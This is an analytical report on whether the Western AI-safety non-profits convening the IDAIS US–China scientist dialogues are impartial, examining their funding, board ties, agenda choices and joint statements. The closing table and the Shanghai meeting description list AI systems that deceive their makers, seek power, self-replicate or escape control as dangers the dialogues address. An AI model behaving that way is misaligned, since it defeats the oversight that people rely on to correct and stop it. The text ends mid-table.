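# Perceived Impartiality of Western AI-Risk Organizations That Convene US–China Scientist Dialogues

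## What the dialogues are and what impartiality asks of a convener

Since 2023 a handful of non-profits have brought together leading AI scientists from China, the United States and other countries to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Governments do not run these meetings, and attendees speak for themselves. The best-known series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), included five meetings between October 2023 and mid-2026. Its organizer is the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), a US non-profit that began as a project of FAR.AI, an American AI safety research group. Both organizations want to reduce extreme risks from AI and want governments to act on those risks.

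A convener with a firm opinion about the subject invites people from two rival states, including its own, and asks everyone to trust the arrangements. Whether participants should trust them depends on what they can fairly expect of a convener.

### Unofficial diplomacy and the people who run it

A Track II dialogue is a meeting of non-officials from rival states who speak in a personal capacity on matters their governments dispute. Jones (2015), in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, lists academics, religious leaders, retired senior officials and staff of non-governmental organizations among the usual participants, and says they are useful because they can bring new ideas and relationships to official diplomacy. According to an article in Canadian Government Executive, "diplomacy" is the wrong word because only people who represent a state can practise it, but organizers do choose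 participants who can influence how their own societies think about the conflict.

Track II dialogues can make officials uneasy because they have influence without authority. In his *Foreword for Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, Shultz recalled that as US Secretary of State he more than once had his department tell a foreign government that Washington had nothing to do with a Track II initiative.

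"Personal capacity" also means different things in different countries. In *International AI safety dialogues*, a guide for organizers published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government ties on average than their American counterparts. Those ties may limit what the Chinese participants can say and may change how others interpret their words. The guide cites as a precedent the Pugwash Conferences, the Cold War meetings of scientists on nuclear weapons, where the Soviet participants were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs. The same house rules can therefore constrain one delegation more than the other.

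If some serving officials attend, the meeting becomes a Track 1.5 dialogue, but the line is not always sharp. On the first day of the Beijing meeting of IDAIS, which was plainly Track II, the scientists agreed on a text among themselves. On the second day, they presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads. FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), describes the officials as enthusiastic, though this is the organizers' own impression. The second day came close to Track 1.5, but *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, lists the Beijing statement under Track 2, along with the one from the first meeting.

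The convener is the organization that starts a dialogue, sets its scope, invites the participants and raises the money. The facilitator chairs or guides the discussion and is often on the convener's staff. Guest and colleagues want facilitators to notice when participants are talking past each other, to supply technical findings that not everyone knows, and to keep the conversation on safety. A co-host is a second institution, often from the other country or a third one, that shares responsibility for the meeting.

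IDAIS says four professors "convened" the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. They started the series together, so half of its founders work in China. SAIF does the organizational work of a convener.

### The five IDAIS meetings

The meetings in the series address two kinds of danger, misuse and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with the help of AI, as when a criminal group uses a model to break into a hospital's network or a terrorist uses one to develop a biological weapon. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them, even if nobody meant any harm. The signatories of the first joint statement (the text that participants sign and publish at the end of a meeting) named both dangers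 (Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). Later meetings gave the two dangers different weight.

| Meeting | Place | Date | Organizers | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS-Oxford | Ditchley Park, near Oxford | October 2023 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, FAR.AI, Ditchley Foundation | Joint action on safety research and regulation, against both misuse and loss of control |
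| IDAIS-Beijing | Aman Summer Palace, Beijing | 10–11 March 2024 | SAIF (then a project of FAR.AI), Beijing Academy of AI | "Red lines" that AI development should not cross |
| IDAIS-Venice | Casa dei Tre Oci, Venice | 6–8 September 2024 | SAIF (then a project of FAR.AI), Berggruen Institute | How to enforce the red lines; preparing for emergencies |
| IDAIS-Shanghai | Shanghai | 22–25 July 2025 | SAIF, Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Shanghai AI Laboratory | AI systems that deceive people, and how to keep advanced systems controllable |
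| IDAIS-London | London | Three days in 2026, reported on 3 June | SAIF, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Cyberattacks and biological misuse |

Published accounts of the dialogues contain a few small errors. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* places the first meeting at Bletchley Park, but the organizers' release comes from Ditchley Park. The magazine may have confused the dialogue with the British government's AI Safety Summit, which met at Bletchley shortly afterwards. FAR.AI's overview page, *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, gives 5 September as the start of the Venice meeting, a day earlier than the announcement made at the time, and lists the Oxford meeting under 31 October, the day the statement came out.

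Retired officials have taken part in the series, which is consistent with Jones's list. *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that former heads of state joined the later part of the Venice programme to hear the scientists' proposals. The IDAIS page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, among the participants at Shanghai.

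Earlier IDAIS meetings focused on systems that escape or deceive their makers, but the London signatories asked states to treat AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse as a common threat. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes loss of control as one of the broader challenges ahead. The convener is still concerned with extreme risk, but the particular risk it emphasizes has changed, so IDAIS is not a campaign about loss of control alone.

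### Impartial and neutral

An impartial host treats the parties even-handedly, and can do so while holding and stating a view on the matter under discussion. A neutral host has no view on the matter and no stake in it, though people often use the two words interchangeably. If a health charity invited two hostile neighbouring countries to talk about malaria, nobody would want it to be neutral about malaria, but both countries would object if it showed the draft agreement to one of them first.

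At an event reported in Duke University's *Viewing conflicts as problems to be solved can help diplomacy*, Jones said that impartiality "means very different things to human rights proponents and conflict resolution workers." For rights advocates, it means applying human rights norms, most of which exist to protect the weak from the strong, so an advocate can apply the same norm to everyone and still side mostly with one party. For conflict resolution workers, it means treating the parties themselves evenly.

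An AI-risk organization that convenes a dialogue is both an advocate and a host. As an advocate, it holds that nobody, in any country, should build systems that people cannot control. As a host, it owes the Chinese and American participants the same hearing. It can be impartial between the participants without being neutral about extreme AI risk. Asking it to be neutral as well would be incoherent, because an organization with no opinion on that risk would be unlikely to convene the dialogue.

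The IDAIS organizers have been open about their views. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, signed the Oxford statement, as did Fynn Heide, who was the press contact for the meeting and later co-founded SAIF. Heads of co-hosting institutions have signed too. The signatory list in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* includes Dawn Nakagawa, president of the Berggruen Institute, for Venice, and Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, for Beijing and Venice. A host who signs a statement can no longer claim to be neutral about it. The host may still have run the discussion fairly, but a sceptical participant has reason to look more closely at who drafted the statement.

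Impartiality affects most of a convener's decisions. Guest and colleagues say that a dialogue should not be biased for or against the United States or China, and that people should be able to see this. They recommend non-partisan funding, participants from third countries, translators, facilitators who avoid seeming judgemental about anyone's perspective, and a relatively neutral venue, such as Singapore or Switzerland. IDAIS has so far met twice in China and three times in Europe, but never in the United States, Singapore or Switzerland. A strict reader could object that the European hosts Britain and Italy are American allies, but the two meetings in China, held with Chinese co-hosts, are still some evidence of impartiality.

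Heide wrote the guide with two others, and it came out on the same day as the Oxford statement. It is good evidence of how people close to IDAIS understood their duties at the start, but a weaker outside standard to hold them to.

### Bias towards a country and bias towards a view of risk

A participant who calls a convener biased may mean that it favours, or is seen to favour, one country's interests over the other's (national bias) or one view of which AI risks matter and what should be done about them (agenda bias).

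A conference that FAR.AI held in Washington in mid-2025 is enough to raise suspicion of national bias, though it is weak evidence of actual bias. FAR.AI held it with several American think tanks, including the Center for a New American Security and RAND, and the topics included export controls on semiconductors and national defence. FAR.AI's press release, which accompanies the Venice announcement in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, lists among the proposals a congressman's bill to require location checks on chips to prevent smuggling. China is the main target of American chip controls. A Chinese scientist who knew that SAIF grew out of FAR.AI, and that the two teams remain in close contact, might well wonder whether the convener favoured the United States. But SAIF had become independent by then, and an organization can host a debate on export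 controls without favouring them.

Guest and colleagues' guide is most careful about national bias when it sets the scope of a dialogue, but that scope is also an example of agenda bias. The guide covers only dialogues on catastrophic risks from "alignment failures", in which an AI system pursues aims its designers did not intend. Guest and colleagues sensibly argue that a meeting on every possible harm would treat each one superficially, and they say that other risks matter and deserve their own dialogues. But a researcher who worries more about unemployment or surveillance would find the main question settled before the first session. That researcher could come from either country, so a dialogue can be scrupulously fair between the two countries and still strongly favour one view of AI.

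Every meeting has a limited scope, and scientists who dislike it can decline the invitation, so a narrow scope is not in itself bias. The complaint is stronger when the convener also has preferred remedies and the discussion leaves little room to reject them. Guest and colleagues seem aware of this problem. Their plan includes licences for the largest training runs, but they warn organizers against assuming that such measures are desirable and ask them to let participants shape the results.

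The two biases affect each other, which may be why people confuse them. The guide advises organizers to avoid military applications, because talk of national security encourages each side to see the other's gain as its own loss, whereas accidents might hurt everyone. This probably makes the dialogue fairer between the countries, but it does so by narrowing the agenda. A position on risk can also look like national bias. A proposal to slow the development of the most powerful models may come purely from a view about risk and apply equally to every developer, yet whichever country is behind can see it as favoring its rival. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that Beijing, while saying it takes AI safety seriously, has objected to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up. Jones's point about norms applies here too,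 except that the two sides would not agree on which of them is the weak one.

### The official dialogue between the two governments

The unofficial meetings now exist alongside an official dialogue. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 without formalizing it, Lim and Kok report, and on 20 September US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told reporters that it had been established. Four days later, China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI within their regular trade consultations, according to 秦 (2026), in *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign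 ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

A Taiwanese news report, 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but it remains unconfirmed whether officials met that day. The two presidents did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called there for closer coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. Bessent said afterwards that they had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI, the subject that Guest and colleagues would rather leave out. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks contains that agreement.

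Outside scientists have no role in the official dialogue in any of these accounts. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade talks, chaired the first round. Lim and Kok list private-sector involvement as a missing element in Washington's proposed alert system for AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects that system to need its own technical staff, and suggested in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that they could work through existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies.

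## Who runs the dialogues and who pays for them

Outside scientists have no visible role in the official talks between Washington and Beijing, so they still depend on private organizations to bring them together. An invitee who distrusted those organizations could look up their stated aims, place of registration, board members, donors, other work and leaders' previous jobs. For IDAIS, the main organizations to check are FAR.AI, SAIF, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

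### FAR.AI

Adam Gleave and Karl Berzins founded FAR.AI in 2022 and still lead it from California, Gleave as chief executive and Berzins as president. Gleave wrote his doctorate at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, one of the four professors behind IDAIS. The organization says in *FAR.AI is an AI security research and adoption non-profit* that it is motivated by "the potential risks posed by rapid advances in AI capabilities". It does laboratory research, funds other researchers, tests unreleased models for their developers, publishes safety rankings of models and advises governments.

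FAR.AI, a US 501(c)(3) charity, posts its tax returns for 2022 to 2024 on a page headed *We are committed to transparency*, so outsiders can check its accounts fairly easily. On the same page, it promises to take no more than 10% of its revenue from for-profit AI developers. Its consulting fees are far below that limit. Longterm Wiki's *Far Ai Inc*, a copy of ProPublica's page on the charity, lists 2024 revenue of $24.3 million, of which 95.7% was donations and only 1.8%, about $430,000, was payment for services. Donors therefore have far more opportunity to influence FAR.AI than paying clients do.

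*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists FAR.AI's main supporters for 2025: Coefficient Giving (the new name of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy), the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the AI Safety Fund, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These donors are not all independent of one another. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also paid to set up CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University that studies technology and national security. The Survival and Flourishing Fund names Moskovitz as a source for some of its 2026 grants, along with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. FAR.AI seems aware that its circle of donors is small, since it asks readers of its newsletter *From Discovery to Deployment* for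 introductions to funders outside "the traditional AI safety space".

Public filings do not always name the original donor. Grantable's *Far Ai Inc*, a compilation of tax data, lists $15.4 million in grants to FAR.AI under 2025, of which $14.4 million (about 94%) came through National Philanthropic Trust. The trust holds accounts for wealthy people, who advise it on where to send their money, and its tax return does not have to match each grant to a donor. A Chinese scientist who read the filings would see the trust's name, rather than the original donor's, beside that $14.4 million.

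FAR.AI also works for governments, and all those named in its announcements are Western. The European Commission's AI Office chose it to lead a three-year project on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, as FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026). It is also a subcontractor on another part of the same tender, which covers harmful manipulation. NIST (2024), the US federal standards agency, listed FAR.AI as a member of its AI Safety Institute's consortium. FAR.AI also works with Britain's AI safety institute, although it uses the word "contract" only for the European work. It is setting up a policy research team and names the British, US and EU governments as partners for that team.

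### The Safe AI Forum and its separation from FAR.AI

The Safe AI Forum (SAIF) has a narrower role. It describes its mission as global coordination that minimizes extreme AI risks and shares AI's benefits among everyone. It runs IDAIS, researches AI governance, and advises other non-profits with similar aims. It began in 2023 as a fiscally sponsored project of FAR.AI.

In fiscal sponsorship, an established charity lends its legal status to a project that has none. Donors give money to the sponsor, which holds it, answers to the tax authorities for it and usually employs the project's staff. The project's leaders decide on the daily work, but in the most common form of sponsorship, the project is legally part of the sponsor, whose board has final authority.

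FAR.AI shared the aims of SAIF, which it sponsored, and described their missions as "overlapping" in *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). Not every sponsorship implies shared aims. Players Philanthropy Fund sponsored FAR.AI itself for most of 2022, but an outsider cannot infer FAR.AI's opinions from that, because the charity sponsors many unrelated causes. FAR.AI, which has strong views on AI risk, also helped to run the Oxford meeting that the four professors convened. *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023) credits it with both organizing and facilitating the event.

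Sources differ on when SAIF separated from FAR.AI. FAR.AI's overview page *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024. But the Singapore Conference on AI's *Fynn Heide* (2025) still described SAIF as a sponsored project on 26 April 2025, and FAR.AI announced on 1 May that the transfer was complete. Most likely, the move began in 2024 and took some months. Either way, the July 2025 meeting in Shanghai was the first IDAIS that SAIF ran as an independent organization.

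When SAIF became independent, it got its own board and accounts. Donors can now give to it directly, and FAR.AI's directors can no longer stop a SAIF project by withholding money. SAIF is also no longer legally part of FAR.AI's other work. A month after the announcement, FAR.AI held its Washington conference, where Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an American advocacy group, said he hoped for "a new alliance between innovation and American values". If a Chinese participant had complained about that line, SAIF could truthfully have said that another organization hosted the event.

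FAR.AI and SAIF remain connected, however, through Gleave, who runs FAR.AI and joined SAIF's board to provide "continuity and strategic guidance". He joined in a personal capacity, not as FAR.AI's delegate, and American law requires him to put SAIF's interests first when he acts as its director. One seat does not give him control unless the board is very small, and FAR.AI's announcement names no other director, so an outsider cannot tell from it how much the seat matters. The Charity Commission's *Trustees SAFE AI LONDON LTD* also lists Gleave as a trustee of Safe AI London, a British charity with a similar name.

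SAIF's staff have worked on China more than FAR.AI's published work suggests. Fynn Heide, the executive director, studied Chinese AI policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization. Before that, he worked on Chinese technology policy at the consultancies Sinolytics and Trivium China and at the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin. His time at Mercator might count against him in Beijing, since the Chinese government sanctioned the institute in 2021 in response to European sanctions over Xinjiang. His co-founder, Conor McGurk, led engineers at Meta and was a consultant at Deloitte, according to FAR.AI's page *Conor McGurk*.

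Other SAIF staff, by contrast, have ties to Chinese institutions. Saad Siddiqui, a policy researcher, has a master's degree from Tsinghua University, according to SCAI's *Saad Siddiqui* (2025). Yawen Duan, a senior researcher, came from Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. He led work there on a framework for managing AI risks that Concordia published with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a co-host of the 2025 meeting. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises his current project in *Safe AI Forum*. Fellows would work on how Chinese and Western institutions might recognize each other's safety tests, and on what the two sides should do in an AI emergency. SAIF would prefer applicants with native or bilingual Chinese.

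### The two university centres

CHAI and the Oxford Martin initiative are harder to examine because each is part of a university rather than a separate charity. Neither files a tax return like FAR.AI's or answers to its own charity board.

Russell founded CHAI in 2016 with a grant of about $5.6 million from Open Philanthropy. CHAI aims to make AI systems compatible with what humans want. It was a partner in the Oxford meeting, and Russell has connected it to every meeting since.

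The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted the London meeting. Its co-director, Robert Trager, is also international governance lead at GovAI, according to Future Impact's *Meet our project leads!*. Siddiqui works for SAIF and is also an affiliate of the initiative. The initiative therefore knew SAIF well before the meeting. That probably made the event easier to organize, but it makes the initiative less useful as an outside check on SAIF's choices.

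GovAI has never organized IDAIS, but it has links to most of the organizations that have. Heide and Siddiqui both spent time there before SAIF, Trager holds a post there now, and GovAI is a subcontractor on FAR.AI's European project. It has also received $2.5 million in general support from Open Philanthropy. An outsider might see these organizations as a single network. The innocent explanation is that few people know both Chinese AI policy and the technical literature on extreme risk, and GovAI was one of the first places to hire them. But members of a small professional circle are also likely to agree on many things before they invite anyone else.

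### The money behind the dialogues

SAIF's known donors are Open Philanthropy and the Packard Foundation, a Californian family foundation better known for funding conservation and reproductive health. The Packard Foundation lists its grants to SAIF under the organization's full legal name, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*. FAR.AI's page *Grantmaking* and Open Philanthropy's list of grants show two large sums that went to FAR.AI for other purposes.

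| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, undated | SAIF | $1,167,513 in two grants | Work on AI policy |
| Packard Foundation, 2025 | SAIF | $300,000 | IDAIS |
| Packard Foundation, 2026 | SAIF | $150,000 | Core support for IDAIS |
| Open Philanthropy, undated, in *Grantmaking* | FAR.AI | $12 million | FAR.AI's own grants to researchers |
| Open Philanthropy, 2024 | FAR.AI | $1.7 million over three years | A shared office in Berkeley |

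Open Philanthropy gave 72% of SAIF's known grants, which total about $1.6 million. Its grants came from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, so it was backing a view of AI risk as well as a series of meetings. Packard's grants are smaller, but they are the only ones in the table earmarked for IDAIS. Its 2026 grant came from its budget for democracy, rights and governance, which suggests that the dialogues can also appeal to a donor outside AI safety.

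The table is probably incomplete. No tax return from SAIF is available to show what share of its budget these grants cover or whether someone else gave more. FAR.AI's accounts do not show what the early meetings cost either, because money for a sponsored project is combined with the sponsor's other income.

Hosts can also contribute rooms, meals, translators and staff time, none of which appears in a list of grants. Noema reported that the Venice meeting took place in the Berggruen Institute's building. The Chinese co-hosts in Beijing and Shanghai may have covered some local costs, but there are no public figures for any contributions. The Beijing co-host was the Beijing Academy of AI, which Guest and colleagues describe as a quasi-government body with funding from the central government and the city. If it contributed, some of the support for that meeting came from the Chinese state. The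 public grant lists may therefore overstate the American share of IDAIS's support.

### Pugwash and Cyrus Eaton

The Pugwash Conferences suggest that a donor can damage a dialogue's reputation. They are named after the village in Nova Scotia where Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, hosted and paid for the first meeting in 1957. Eaton argued publicly for better relations with the Soviet Union and accepted its Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. Guest and colleagues, drawing on the historian Paul Rubinson, say that Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because it took a lot of money from a man whom people saw as biased towards communism.

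Outsiders knew Eaton was the donor but could not see the scientists' discussion, and his politics would not have shown them whether it was fair. Most Track II meetings have the same problem. Confidentiality helps participants speak freely, but it leaves everyone else to judge the meeting by its guest list and funding.

Suspicion of communist sympathies also made Pugwash less useful to the American government. Guest and colleagues report that President Lyndon Johnson's administration avoided engaging with it for fear that opponents would accuse the White House of dealing with communist stooges. Other groups stayed away because they thought Pugwash was too anti-communist. Better funding would have removed one argument for suspecting communist sympathies, but it would probably have done little to satisfy the groups that thought Pugwash too anti-communist. An organization that convenes people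 from two hostile states should expect some accusations of bias however carefully it chooses its donors, and those accusations alone do not show whether it is biased or toward which side.

The guide recommends non-partisan funding, mainly meaning money from foundations not strongly associated with a political party or with a particularly hawkish or dovish attitude to the participating countries. Packard seems to meet this standard. Open Philanthropy probably does too, although an American sceptic could point to Moskovitz's large personal donations to Democratic campaigns.

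This definition would exclude a funder like Eaton, but it would admit a foundation that paid only for meetings about human extinction, if that foundation had no party affiliation and no strong opinion about China. It protects a dialogue against national bias but does almost nothing to prevent bias in the choice of topics. SAIF's largest known donor is the kind of funder whose influence on topics the definition does not cover.

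### National bias, agenda bias or neither

A fact about a convener is evidence of bias only if it is more likely to be true of a biased convener than of a fair one. Many of the facts above fail that test. Any American charity is legally based in the United States, and most have American donors. Membership of the NIST consortium is weak evidence because Google, IBM and several universities are also members. McGurk's years at Meta and Deloitte don't suggest either kind of bias, and fiscal sponsorship is a common way to start a non-profit.

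The evidence for national bias is stronger when it involves people or institutions with a position on US–China competition. CSET studies technology from an American national security standpoint. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive behind Schmidt Sciences, chaired a federal commission that urged the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. Together with FAR.AI's conference on export controls and defence, these connections would give a cautious Chinese official reasonable grounds to ask questions. But they all concern FAR.AI, which no longer runs the dialogues. They bear on SAIF mainly through Gleave's seat on its board and the years of sponsorship, so they were better reasons for suspicion at the Beijing dialogue in 2024 than at the London one in 2026.

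An American who distrusted China could make the same checks and reach the opposite worry. They would find a Chinese co-host with state funding, a researcher from a Beijing organization and a staff member with a Tsinghua degree. Both readers would have their facts right. A convener that wants to work in both countries needs contacts in both, and each set of contacts can look compromising to people in the other country.

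The evidence for agenda bias is much stronger. SAIF's stated mission is to minimize extreme AI risks, its largest known donor gave under a programme on risks from advanced AI, and the people around it come largely from organizations that share this concern. SAIF therefore probably holds a firm view of AI risk. It also seems to prefer some remedies, since its researchers are already working on shared safety tests and emergency procedures.

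The donors probably chose people who already agreed with them, rather than buying these opinions. Russell was warning about advanced AI before CHAI existed, and Heide's guide already favoured dialogues on catastrophic risk in 2023. If so, the organizers aren't just saying what they are paid to say, but the field of conveners is no more balanced. Scientists who wanted a US–China dialogue on AI and unemployment would need a different donor, and might never hold it without one.

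Funding could also make it hard for SAIF to change its priorities. If its staff concluded that surveillance deserved as much attention as loss of control, they would have to explain to their largest known donor why a grant for reducing risks from advanced AI should pay for work on surveillance. The move towards cyberattacks and biological misuse in London would have been easier to explain, because both are still extreme risks. Packard's support might give SAIF a little more freedom, but Packard gave its money for IDAIS, a series whose subject is already set.

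## How the organizers' view of AI risk shapes agenda, invitations and statements

When donors and staff share an opinion about AI risk, it affects a dialogue through particular choices: what the meeting covers, who comes, what the guests read, how the facilitator guides them and what goes into the joint statement. The shared opinion does not by itself decide what happens. Guest and colleagues touched on all of these choices in a 2023 guide, which Heide helped to write before he co-founded SAIF. The guide is not a record of the meetings, and IDAIS has departed from it in places.

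### Scope

Guest and colleagues' rule against partisanship covers countries and political parties, but not opinions about AI. They set catastrophic risk from misaligned systems as the subject in advance.

Some AI researchers believe that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and others think this is unlikely or too remote to plan for. The two groups could debate this at a meeting about which AI risks deserve international cooperation, but when a meeting is about how to prevent catastrophic misalignment, the doubters have to accept the premise for a few days or dispute the reason for the meeting.

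The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai kept to that scope, but others in the series did not. The Oxford signatories also warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, and misuse was the main subject in London. London was a different kind of dialogue under the guide's classification, and Guest and colleagues caution that some of their advice might not suit a meeting about misuse. The guide therefore shouldn't be read as a set of rules that IDAIS follows.

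The five meetings still left little room for subjects that some governments care about more. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes a ministerial meeting that China hosted at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which opened the day after the IDAIS meeting in the same city ended. More than 30 other countries and international organizations took part. China's science minister named technological monopolies and unequal access to AI as major challenges, and the official summary put little emphasis on risk prevention. The IDAIS scientists had discussed systems that deceive people. An official who thought unequal access was the main problem could fairly call the IDAIS agenda one-sided, even if the organizers had treated all their Chinese guests courteously.

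### Invitations

Guest and colleagues advise organizers to choose people who will engage constructively, such as those keen to work with others to improve AI safety. Their list of desirable traits is adapted from specialists in Track II diplomacy, including Jones. According to the list, a good participant follows the dialogue's rules, knows the people the dialogue is meant to influence, looks beyond official positions, gets on with others and has a reputation for honesty.

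Most of these traits are unrelated to AI, but guests should also want to solve the issues under discussion and appreciate how difficult they might be. A scientist who considers catastrophic misalignment a distraction could lack both qualities, however honest and well connected.

There is a practical case for choosing guests this way, since people who deny that a problem exists are unlikely to spend three days looking for solutions. Practitioners who run dialogues between hostile groups recommend much the same traits, but they mostly work on violent conflicts, where nobody doubts that people are dying. Experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so preferring guests who want to solve the problem also favors one side of that disagreement.

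To guard against national bias at this stage, the guide advises organizers to invite people with diverse views about the other countries, so that a delegation does not consist entirely of hawks or doves. Guest and colleagues do not recommend a similar mix of views about AI risk, so an organizer could follow their advice fully and still invite only people who agree about that risk.

Some of their other suggestions could narrow the range of opinion further. They want mainly technical participants, because technical problems more often have clear right answers and working on them together builds trust. That is reasonable, but it would leave few economists and labour specialists. To keep know-how from spreading, they suggest that organizers might leave out researchers who are directly advancing the most capable systems, unless their presence seems especially valuable. Those researchers may be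 the best placed to dispute claims about what such systems can do. IDAIS has not excluded developers. Concordia AI notes that a co-founder of Stepfun, a Chinese AI start-up, signed the Shanghai statement.

### Briefing material

Guest and colleagues, following Jones, describe three kinds of input that a facilitator can bring to a discussion. Theoretical inputs are existing ideas and findings. Content observations help participants understand each other, for example when two of them use the same word differently. Process observations are about how the meeting is going. Jones once noticed that two groups each thought their own side's politics was messy and the other's orderly, so each expected the other to move first. He broke the deadlock by pointing this out.

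The convener's view can have the most influence through theoretical inputs. Guest and colleagues suggest telling participants about recent safety research and about policies that AI governance specialists have already proposed. The policies they describe include licences for the largest training runs, safety tests before release, and government tracking of large clusters of AI chips. They also list the five practices for AI companies, such as outside audits, that had the most support in a survey of 51 experts. For each practice, 98% of respondents agreed that companies should adopt it.

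Guest and colleagues point out that the survey behind that figure seems to have covered only Western experts, and that vague wording may have made agreement look stronger than it was. They propose using the dialogues to find out whether Chinese experts agree and whether the practices would work in Chinese companies. If an organizer presented the list as settled expert opinion rather than as a set of questions, Chinese guests would start by responding to a Western consensus.

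The Oxford statement, released on the same day as the guide, shares many of its proposals. The signatories called for outside audits, proof of safety before deployment, government monitoring of large data centres and a record of AI incidents, all of which have close counterparts in the guide. They asked for compulsory registration of powerful models, a milder measure than the guide's licences. They also made demands that are not in the guide, including that developers spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. The organizers' reading material may have shaped the statement, or everyone may have read the same prominent papers that year, as Guest and colleagues say that they drew on prominent proposals. The two documents alone cannot show which explanation is right.

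### Steering the discussion

Guest and colleagues tell facilitators to keep participants on the subject of safety. They worry that people who hear how powerful AI might become will want to build it faster, and say they and their acquaintances have seen this reaction repeatedly. They think the benefits of AI already have plenty of advocates, while the risks can sound speculative and are harder to grasp.

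They give gentler advice on manner, suggesting that facilitators ask open-ended questions, restate a participant's view before answering it, point out areas of agreement before exploring disagreements, and encourage the group to identify shared goals at the start. These are ordinary good habits for a chair, and they would help a sceptic get a hearing. But if the group has already agreed that its goal is to reduce catastrophic risk, a guest who later argues that the risk is small will seem to be going back on the agreement.

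The guide's list of possible harms shows the organizers' view most plainly. A dialogue might interest people more in AI's power than in its dangers. It might reduce the influence of people who care about safety, for instance if outsiders accused them of consorting with an adversary. It could also spread knowledge of how to build stronger systems. Guest and colleagues do not list the opposite error, in which participants leave with an exaggerated idea of the danger and press their governments for costly, unnecessary rules. A convener without a view on AI risk would probably have worried about both.

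Honest discussion is still possible. The guide also asks organizers to give participants a real part in shaping the results, and Turing Award winners are hard to steer. Accounts of IDAIS by its organizers and hosts only outline what was said. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, for example, mentions that scientists in Beijing shared their research agendas and discussed possible regulation, but does not describe any disagreement. The joint statements are the main public evidence of what the discussions produced.

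### The five joint statements

The Center for Human-Compatible AI published the Oxford statement in English and Chinese. The next two statements are IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from Beijing, and its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), from Venice. Concordia AI summarized the Shanghai text. Tsinghua AIR, Ya-Qin Zhang's institute at Tsinghua University, published the London text in English and Chinese in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), which also gives the meeting's dates, 17–19 April 2026, and venue, the Royal Society.

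| Meeting | Main danger | Demands on developers | Demands on governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | Show regulators that systems will not cross red lines; spend a third of AI research budgets on safety | Register the most capable models; monitor large data centres; be able to shut systems down |
| Beijing, 2024 | Systems that copy or improve themselves, seek power, deceive their makers, carry out cyberattacks or help design weapons of mass destruction | Demonstrate that systems will not cross these red lines | Register models and large training runs; make access to world markets depend on meeting global standards |
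| Venice, 2024 | Loss of control and malicious use | Present a detailed argument for a powerful system's safety before deploying it | Set up an international body to prepare for AI emergencies; pay for research on verification |
| Shanghai, 2025 | Systems that deceive people and escape control | Give assurances of safety | Commit to global red lines that others can verify; invest in systems that are safe by design |
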